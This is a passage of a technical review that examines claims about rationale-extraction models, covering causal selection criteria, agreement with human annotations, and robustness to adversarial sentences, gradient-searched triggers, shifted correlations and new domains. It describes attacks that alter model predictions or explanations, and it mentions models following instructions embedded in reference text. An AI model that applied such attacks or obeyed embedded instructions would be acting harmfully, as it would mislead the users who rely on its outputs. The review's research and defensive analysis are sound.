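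The most likely explanation is that the two groups trained RNP differently, since its training is unstable. RNP's 2024 aroma score of 43.5 is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 21.7. Four runs at about 54 and one near zero would give these figures. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports that RNP, when trained on aroma or palate, selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during each of the first seven passes through the data. A run that keeps selecting the verdict will have a low F1 even if the aroma sentence predicts the label better.

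RNP has a third appearance score, 8.1, from the original InvRat experiment by Chang and colleagues. That experiment used far fewer training reviews, which were also more strongly correlated, so it was not a repeat of the same test.

### What remains of the causal gain

RNP's 2024 scores are higher than InvRat's copied scores in all nine combinations of aspect and length, and higher than Interventional Rationalization's in eight. The two causal methods' scores probably came from a setup in which every method scored lower, which seems a more likely explanation for the gap than the causal methods making selection worse.

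Liu and colleagues report that MRD beats Interventional Rationalization by more than 10 points in 14 of 18 beer and hotel comparisons, and they take this to confirm that adding penalties to MMI has limited value. But RNP, which has no penalty for spurious features, also beats Interventional Rationalization in 14 of the 18, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from differences in code and training.

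If correlated aspects were RNP's main problem, RNP should also do much better on the decorrelated reviews. In the A2I paper, Liu and colleagues ran it on those reviews at the same three lengths. Its F1 was lower than on the correlated reviews in five of nine cases, including all three for appearance. Palate was the only aspect where its F1 was higher at every length. They used a single random seed, so individual differences are unreliable, but the results show no sign that the correlations generally lower F1 by much.

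The best remaining evidence for a causal criterion is MRD's lead over the rerun RNP. MRD has the higher F1 in all nine beer comparisons, by 9.4 points on average. However, MRD and MCD also train their predictors on full reviews, and RNP does not. For MCD, this training is a more plausible source of the gain than the criterion, which has the same optimum as MMI if the predictor is perfect. A cleaner test would give RNP's predictor the same training and change only the extractor's objective.

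Differences between the newer methods are also hard to attribute to the criterion. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tried MCD with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The criterion stays the same because both divergences are zero exactly when the two predictions match. Yet F1 rose from 63.9 to 65.9 on appearance and from 53.1 to 58.0 on palate, and fell from 65.8 to 62.2 on aroma. The new appearance score is slightly above MRD's, but appearance scores had little room to improve. People marked 18.5% of the words, so a model that selects only 10% can't score above about 70.

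The hotel reviews have a similar baseline problem. A2I's largest gain over RNP is on service, from 33.5 to 47.1, but that RNP score is copied from the FR paper. The MRD paper reports 43.1 for RNP on the same dataset at about the same rationale length, which would reduce the gain to 4.0 points. With the MRD paper's RNP scores, A2I's gains on location and cleanliness would fall below one point.

### Pretrained encoders

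Most of these models process text with GRUs, small recurrent networks trained on the reviews. BERT and ELECTRA are larger networks pretrained on a great deal of other text, so they might select better rationales. Liu and colleagues compared all three networks on decorrelated appearance reviews, with rationales about as long as the human ones. They copied the RNP and FR scores from the FR paper.

| Encoder | F1 of RNP | F1 of FR | F1 of MCD |
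|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 72.3 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| ELECTRA | 13.7 | 14.6 | 85.2 |
| BERT | 14.7 | 29.8 | 87.1 |

Selecting 18.5% of the words at random would give an F1 of about 18.5. RNP with BERT scored below that, so its training had evidently failed. Correlated aspects are an unlikely explanation, because RNP scored 72.3 with GRUs on the same reviews. MCD's lead of 72 points with BERT therefore shows mainly that training a large encoder succeeded with MCD and failed with RNP. That is a practical advantage, but not evidence that MCD identifies causes. With GRUs, MCD scored slightly lower than FR, which has no causal criterion.

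Liu and colleagues suggest that large encoders overfit more easily and that spurious correlations make this worse. But they call the obstacles to using such encoders "mysterious" and warn that results with them are very sensitive to training settings. They ask researchers to test their claims on small models until someone resolves the problem.

The MRD paper also compares the methods using BERT, with about 10% of words selected. On appearance, InvRat scored 36.7, Causal Rationalization 39.0 and MRD 54.6. On aroma, the scores were 33.2, 49.1 and 55.1. Liu and colleagues copied every score except MRD's from the Causal Rationalization paper, which used decorrelated reviews of at most 120 words and tested on 200 of them. They appear to have trained MRD on the original reviews, so the comparison mixes two datasets. MRD's appearance score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation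 of 8.8.

Another weakness of the copied InvRat score is that it relies on environments built from estimated ratings. These environments depend on each review's ratings for the other aspects, but the public version of the decorrelated data includes only one aspect rating per review. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to estimate the missing ratings from the text.

Design choices unrelated to causation can affect agreement with human annotations as much as the selection criterion does. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on scattered selections, F1 on the appearance aspect rose from 28.0 to 39.0 for Causal Rationalization and from 26.7 to 36.7 for InvRat. Human annotations are usually unbroken passages, so a model that selects unbroken passages has an advantage whether or not those passages cause the label.

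The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, can reverse the ranking of two methods. Zhang and colleagues first reported a palate F1 of 22.4 for FR and 26.5 for Causal Rationalization. With a learning rate one fifth as large, FR reached 31.8, and its accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. They had chosen a higher rate for FR because its accuracy dropped somewhat at the low rate they used for their own method.

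### A comparison with Llama

A language model can also select a rationale when asked. In the A2I paper, Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. They fine-tuned one version on the class labels and prompted another with one positive and one negative example, each with its rationale. In the table, the A2I models selected about 10% of the words, and the beer results are for the decorrelated reviews.

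| Model | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| RNP with A2I | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| FR with A2I | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

Liu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned Llama with A2I models that select about 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. They did not limit the length of Llama's rationales because language models are bad at counting. Llama's precision and recall on beer reviews imply that it selected about 9% to 11% of the words, so the fair comparison is with A2I at 10%. A2I at 10% is clearly ahead of Llama on aroma and palate, but slightly behind on appearance.

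With two examples in its prompt, Llama did about as badly on beer reviews as random selection. In one printed response, it quoted praise for the flavour, the aftertaste and the beer overall to explain a label for appearance. It seems to have misinterpreted the task, since the same kind of prompt worked fairly well on hotel reviews. On hotel cleanliness, 53% of the fine-tuned version's responses named no class, so Liu and colleagues did not report its accuracy.

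This experiment is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable. Many could probably find the sentence about aroma from a one-line instruction. Even a perfect F1 score would not show that a language model had based its prediction on the words it quoted, because it reads the whole review and nothing guarantees that the other words did not affect the prediction.

### Do annotators mark causes?

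Liu and colleagues argue that annotators assign a label after observing its causes, so overlap between the selected words and those the annotators mark is "a robust metric for rationale causality". The argument is good when the same person reads a text, labels it and marks the reasons. Measuring agreement can also expose errors that accuracy misses, as it did when RNP's extractor began by encoding palate labels in the first word.

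However, the beer annotations don't fit the argument well. As Chang and colleagues describe, the reviewers gave the ratings, and other people later marked which aspect each sentence was about. A model gets credit for selecting the words "as for aroma" in one review they print because the words are in the aroma sentence, although they don't indicate whether the beer smelled good. It gets no credit for selecting a sentence about the brewery, even if the brewery's reputation influenced the rating.

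High agreement on beer reviews is good evidence that a model has found the right topic. It is indirect evidence about causes, and it depends on the assumption that only comments about an aspect determine that aspect's rating. This is plausible for most reviews, but if it is wrong, a higher F1 won't reveal the error, because the annotations rest on the same assumption.

The test reviews are also almost all positive. The annotated sets contain 13 negative reviews out of 936 for appearance, 29 out of 877 for aroma and 20 out of 805 for palate. A model could select the wrong passage in every negative review and lose very little F1. The hotel test sets are almost evenly balanced, so they are more informative about how well a model selects words in negative reviews.

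Better agreement with human annotations does not imply more accurate predictions. On correlated aroma reviews with about 10% of words selected, MCD's F1 was 13.7 points higher than FR's, but its accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 87.7% for FR.

Under a distribution shift, agreement with human annotations can rise while accuracy falls. When Zhang and colleagues lowered FR's learning rate in their experiment with planted punctuation, its aroma F1 rose from 27.0 to 42.7, above the 37.8 of Causal Rationalization. But its accuracy on the shifted test data fell from 84.5% to 65.3%, more than doubling its error rate. Without planted punctuation, the same change lowered accuracy by only about 4 points.

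## Whether selecting features makes predictions more robust

A rationale could protect a prediction as well as explain it. In the A2I paper, Liu and colleagues mention that a predictor trained on extracted rationales may be more robust, because the extractor has removed irrelevant and harmful text. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The predictor receives only the rationale.
2. The extractor leaves harmful features out of the rationale.
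3. Therefore, harmful features can't change the prediction.

Premise 1 is the exclusion guarantee, which holds for text models that blank out the unselected words but not for many graph models. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which nothing in the design guarantees. The extractor reads the whole input, so text that would mislead an ordinary classifier can mislead the extractor too. In an example from *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), a text about a film also criticizes a TV adaptation, and this criticism leads a small rationale model to the wrong label. A version trained on a larger model's rationales predicts the correct label.

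Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose someone adds a sentence to a beer review. The extractor might leave that sentence out but select different words from the rest of the review because of it. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only if the extractor selects the same words as before.

Selection can also make the harm from misleading text worse. A misleading five-word sentence makes up 5% of a full-text classifier's input when the review is 100 words long. If the extractor selects ten words, including those five, the sentence makes up half of the predictor's input.

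Whether the extractor leaves out harmful features depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Researchers have studied three kinds of change:

- Added text: someone inserts new text into the input, and the correct label stays the same.
- Changed correlations: a familiar feature becomes a weaker predictor of the label or starts to predict the opposite label.
- New domains: the inputs come from another source, such as restaurant reviews instead of film reviews.

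### Adding a misleading sentence

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested how added text affects models on five tasks. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, and in SQuAD, it finds the answer in the passage. The other two tasks are classifying beer reviews by appearance and hotel reviews by cleanliness. The extractor selects whole sentences in the first three tasks and single words in the reviews.

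At test time only, they added one of three kinds of text to the start or end of each input:

- a random sequence of words,
- a random sentence from Wikipedia,
- an adversarial sentence that resembles real evidence but doesn't change the correct answer.

For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the adversarial sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." For a positive beer review, it was "The tea looks horrible."

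The experiment compared two rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA, with a baseline BERT classifier that reads the full text. VIB keeps the highest-scoring words or sentences, with the share to keep set in advance, while SPECTRA computes the best selection within a fixed limit on its size. Neither rationale model uses a causal criterion, so the experiment tests selection itself.

Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points, even for the full-text classifier, so there was little loss for selection to prevent. The adversarial sentences lowered scores far more. The table shows scores before and after adding them, averaged over the two positions, using F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks.

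| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust, because their scores fell less than the full-text classifier's on four of the five tasks. But on three of those four, the rationale models also scored lower before the attack. After the attack, VIB scored clearly higher than the full-text classifier on beer reviews and FEVER, about the same on MultiRC and slightly lower on SQuAD. SPECTRA scored clearly higher only on beer reviews. On hotel reviews, both rationale models scored at least 20 points lower.

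Premise 2 clearly fails in the hotel result. When the added sentence said that "my car" was dirty or clean, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", VIB selected it half the time. The beer model selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a similar sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

On average, VIB selected 18.4% of the words in the sentences added to hotel reviews. Even this small share can change the prediction, because one word is 20% of a five-word sentence and the word "dirty" can be enough.

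A causal criterion might not have helped here. In ordinary hotel reviews, "dirty" usually describes the hotel and is a good reason for a low cleanliness score, so an extractor trained to find causes should select it. To reject "dirty" in the added sentence, the extractor would have to detect that it describes a car.

Chen and colleagues also broke down VIB's accuracy on FEVER by what the extractor selected when the adversarial sentence was at the start of the passage. "Evidence" means the sentences people had marked.

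| VIB's selection | Share of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1% |
| Evidence and added sentence | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
| Added sentence only | 22% | 73.6% |

The extractor selected the added sentence in 56% of the examples. In the third row, the predictor never received the added sentence, but accuracy was ten points below the 87.8% that VIB reached on unaltered passages. We'd expect this gap if the added sentence had displaced the evidence from the selection. It isn't proof, because the extractor also misses evidence in unaltered passages, and some of these examples may be harder.

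### Position, wording and human supervision

The position of the added sentence had a large effect that the averages don't show. On SQuAD, VIB's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suggest that rationale models learn where evidence usually appears, as full-text models do. The wording of the sentence also mattered, since adding one about an ugly or beautiful carpet to beer reviews reduced VIB's accuracy to 83.1%, compared with 88.0% for the sentence about tea.

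Training the extractor on human-marked evidence raised VIB's scores on unaltered inputs by 2.4 points on FEVER, 3.3 on MultiRC and 9.4 on SQuAD, but these gains disappeared when adversarial sentences were added. Under attack, the supervised and unsupervised versions scored the same on SQuAD and nearly the same on MultiRC (63.7 and 63.6), and the supervised version scored slightly lower on FEVER (81.4 against 82.6).

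The supervised extractor selected the added adversarial sentence in 88% of the FEVER examples, up from 56%. Human-marked evidence often shares words with the claim, so supervision probably trained the extractor to select sentences with this overlap, which the adversarial sentence also has.

Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and training the extractor not to select them. On FEVER, VIB's accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost its score on unaltered passages, and the extractor now selected the adversarial sentence in only 9% of examples. This supports the view that premise 2 is the weak point, since teaching the extractor to ignore irrelevant text removed nearly all the damage. Encouragingly, unrelated Wikipedia sentences were enough to prepare the model for sentences written to mislead it.

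### Changing the rationale without changing the prediction

A stable prediction doesn't guarantee a stable rationale. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for short strings of words, called triggers, that change what the extractor selects but leave the prediction alone. The search tries to

maximize (change in the rationale) − β · (change in the prediction).

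The attack inserts the same five triggers into every input in a dataset. Each trigger is five words long, such as "same however time as only". One version makes the extractor drop the words it had selected before, and another makes it select only the triggers. Both require access to the model's weights and gradients.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues attacked five models, including RNP, VIB, SPECTRA and FR, on five datasets, and found all of them vulnerable. RNP's selection shifted towards punctuation or other meaningless words in 57% of the affected beer reviews. DR, a variant of RNP that trains its two networks at different speeds, selected text about something other than appearance in 48%.

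The experiment shows that users can't infer from a correct prediction that the rationale is sound. It doesn't show that predictions are robust to triggers, because the search favoured triggers that preserved predictions, and the measures of rationale quality include only inputs whose prediction stayed the same.

It is also odd that a model can predict correctly from punctuation. The marks may encode the label, or the predictor may fall back on the more common label when its input is meaningless. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

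None of the tested remedies solved the problem. Models with BERT encoders selected more text after the attack, and models trained on human annotations still dropped annotated words in favour of triggers. Adversarial training, which aims to keep predictions stable under attack, didn't make the rationales much more stable. Triggers developed for one model also worked on others, though less well, so an attacker might not need access to the target model.

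The effect of position differed from what Chen and colleagues found. Triggers near the end of the text did more damage on film reviews and MultiRC. Zhang, Kong and colleagues attribute this to rationales usually being near the end in those datasets. Perhaps no position is safe in general.

### Changed correlations

Selection alone offers little protection when a correlation changes. RNP and InvRat both predict from only a rationale, but RNP selected the planted punctuation in most film reviews, while InvRat never did. DIR, which made small gains on motif graphs, also uses an additional criterion. In these experiments, any protection depended on how researchers trained the extractor.

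Free-text rationales, which a model writes in its own words, relate to robustness differently because the model still reads the entire input. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained language models of 140 to 774 million parameters to output a label followed by an explanation. They tested the models partly on examples where words that correlate with a label in training point to the wrong answer. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, explanations raised the accuracy of BART-base, the smallest model, on these examples by 1.4 points with 1,000 training examples, but lowered it by 4.5 points with 10,000 and 2.8 points with 100,000. Larger models within a family generally benefited more. Correct explanations made BART-large more accurate on these examples, but explanations shuffled between training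 examples made it less accurate. Ross and colleagues conclude that training a model to explain itself can increase its reliance on spurious features.

### New domains

A new domain changes vocabulary, style and text length at once. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained each model on one of six review datasets and tested it on two others without retraining. Three datasets contain film or Yelp reviews, and three contain Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries or musical instruments.

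They tested two kinds of rationale model. HardKuma trains its extractor and predictor together, as RNP does. FRESH first trains a BERT classifier on full texts, scores each word by its importance to that classifier, and then trains a second classifier on the highest-scoring words. The table below shows the models' F1 scores averaged over datasets. The FRESH results use their best word-scoring method, which combines attention weights with gradients.

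| Model | Same domain, full text | Same domain, rationale | New domain, full text | New domain, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardKuma | 78.0 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| FRESH | 81.7 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |

HardKuma scored about 2.6 points below its full-text counterpart in the same domain and 2.2 points below it in new ones. Selection therefore lowered scores by similar amounts in both settings and did not make the model more robust overall. FRESH lost more in new domains, although over two fifths of that loss came from one pair of datasets. In that pair, a FRESH model trained on Yelp reviews scored 59.3 on short film reviews, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model.

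Chrysostomou and Aletras describe the result more favourably. They found no significant difference between HardKuma and the full-text model in 9 of the 12 new-domain tests, and between FRESH and the full-text model in 5. But with only five runs per model, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two models perform equally well. HardKuma differed from the full-text model by more than six points in four tests, but only three of its 12 differences were significant, so at least one gap of that size wasn't. The results suggest that selection often lowers performance only slightly on new domains, which is useful if the rationale is valuable for other reasons.

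Part of the difficulty is that extractors continue to select features in a new domain much as they did in training. HardKuma selected 57% of the words in short film reviews when it had trained on them, but only 14% when it had trained on Yelp. The training domain also affects which words are selected. In one review of a musical instrument, the importance scores of models trained on instruments or music highlighted "sound good", while those of a model trained on groceries highlighted "work great". The grocery model's choice isn't wrong, but it shows that an extractor tends to select the kind of phrase it learned to select in training, which may not be the best evidence in a new domain.

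Standard tests of explanations can also be misleading on new domains. One such test deletes the words an explanation marks as important and measures how much the prediction changes. For a model trained on Yelp, an explanation method called DeepLift scored 0.16 on Yelp and 0.23 on film reviews. But the score for deleting random words also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19, so the explanations hadn't improved relative to chance.

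### Using explanations to guide training

Researchers can use rationales to influence a model that still reads all the text, rather than hiding the unselected parts. Premise 1 then no longer holds, so any gain in robustness has to come from what the model learns.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models with an extra penalty that pushes their attention towards words people had marked. In the clearest test of a new domain, the models had to decide whether a sentence contains an argument, with different topics in the training and test data. For BERT, the penalty raised F1 by 14% on new topics but by only 1% on familiar ones. ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo showed no consistent gain on this task. The BERT result is encouraging, but it comes from only three training runs.

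They also asked whether a rationale's sufficiency predicts how useful it will be. They measured sufficiency as

(probability of the correct label from the full text) − (probability from the rationale alone).

A value near zero means that the model is about as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. Kamp and colleagues expected such rationales to help most in training but found no consistent relation between the value and the benefit. A rationale can be enough for a correct prediction yet add nothing new in training, for instance because the model already relies on those words.

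Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turn the argument around. If causal features make a model more robust, the gain in robustness from an explanation should indicate how causal the explanation is. They train a GNN with a penalty on how strongly its predictions respond to nodes outside the explanation. The Explanation-Generalization Score is then

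(guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy × 100%,

where both models face shifted data and accuracy counts each class equally. If guidance raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, the score is 7.1%.

The experiments used two artificial datasets, in which the label depends on triangles or pentagons in the graph, and two sets of molecules. They created a shift by dividing each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, then training on one quarter and testing on the others. The shift is closer to a new domain than to a reversed correlation, since the test graphs differ in size or type from the training graphs.

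With the known causal subgraphs as explanations, all 32 scores in the paper's main table were positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each score is the largest of three results, one for each test quarter. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent noise, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight. Noise is unlikely to make all 32 scores positive, so guidance probably helped, but the scores overstate the typical gain. These results are also for one type of GNN. With another type, guidance lowered accuracy in some tests on molecules.

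Explanations from eight standard methods did worse than the known subgraphs. On the triangle graphs, many scored exactly zero because Zhang, Betala and Agarwal reduce each method's output to its most common connected pattern, which was often a path of three nodes. Nearly every part of a graph matches such a path, so no nodes were left to penalize and training was the same as without guidance. We can therefore infer little about the original explanation from a score of zero.

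The score alone also can't establish causation, because an explanation that highlights a spurious feature could score well if the shift doesn't change how that feature relates to the label.

### Language models that quote their evidence

When a language model quotes passages to support its answer, there is no guarantee that the rest of the input didn't affect the answer. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), language models predicted from clinical-trial protocols whether the trial would be completed. For 37% of the protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after the evidence it had cited was removed. The model evidently didn't need the quoted passages in those cases, but they weren't necessarily irrelevant, because other passages may have repeated the same evidence.

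Elbakian and Carton (2025) come closer to testing the robustness argument in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*. They gave GPT-4 the whole document, only the passages people had marked as evidence, or the document without those passages. The comparison shows what a very good extractor might achieve. The table gives accuracy in per cent on samples of 300 examples.

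| Task | Whole document | Evidence only | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 89.3 | 82.7 | 66.3 |
| Scientific claims | 84.3 | 90.7 | 63.3 |
| Personal attacks in comments | 77.7 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| Effects of medical treatments | 80.9 | 92.0 | 72.1 |
| Health claims | 73.3 | 85.0 | 67.7 |

Giving the model only the evidence helped on four of the five tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same pattern. The comparison is unfair for personal attacks, because annotators marked passages only in comments that contain an attack, so an empty rationale reveals the label. The same problem may affect the scientific claims, some of which the document neither supports nor contradicts. The gain on medical treatments is better evidence that surrounding text can distract a model. Removing that text lowered accuracy on MultiRC, presumably because it also contained useful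 context.

Elbakian and Carton found similar distraction when GPT-4 quoted its own evidence. In 30 of its 50 errors on scientific claims, it had found the right evidence but also quoted other text. It answered these correctly when given the human-marked evidence. These models are much older than current ones, and the test data contain no deliberate shift, so the size of the benefit today is uncertain.

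Added text can still distract more capable models. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models follow irrelevant instructions embedded in a reference text, and finds that larger models are more easily distracted. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also finds that language models perform worse when the context contains distractors. It proposes training data that mix questions with random documents, unrelated chats and misleading passages. These distractors resemble the Wikipedia sentences that Chen and colleagues added in training, but here the model learns to answer despite them instead of learning to remove them first.

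One could test the robustness argument directly by having one model select passages and a second model answer from those passages alone, then adding distractors or changing the domain. The second model would be protected from anything the first left out, but the first would still have to read the distractors.
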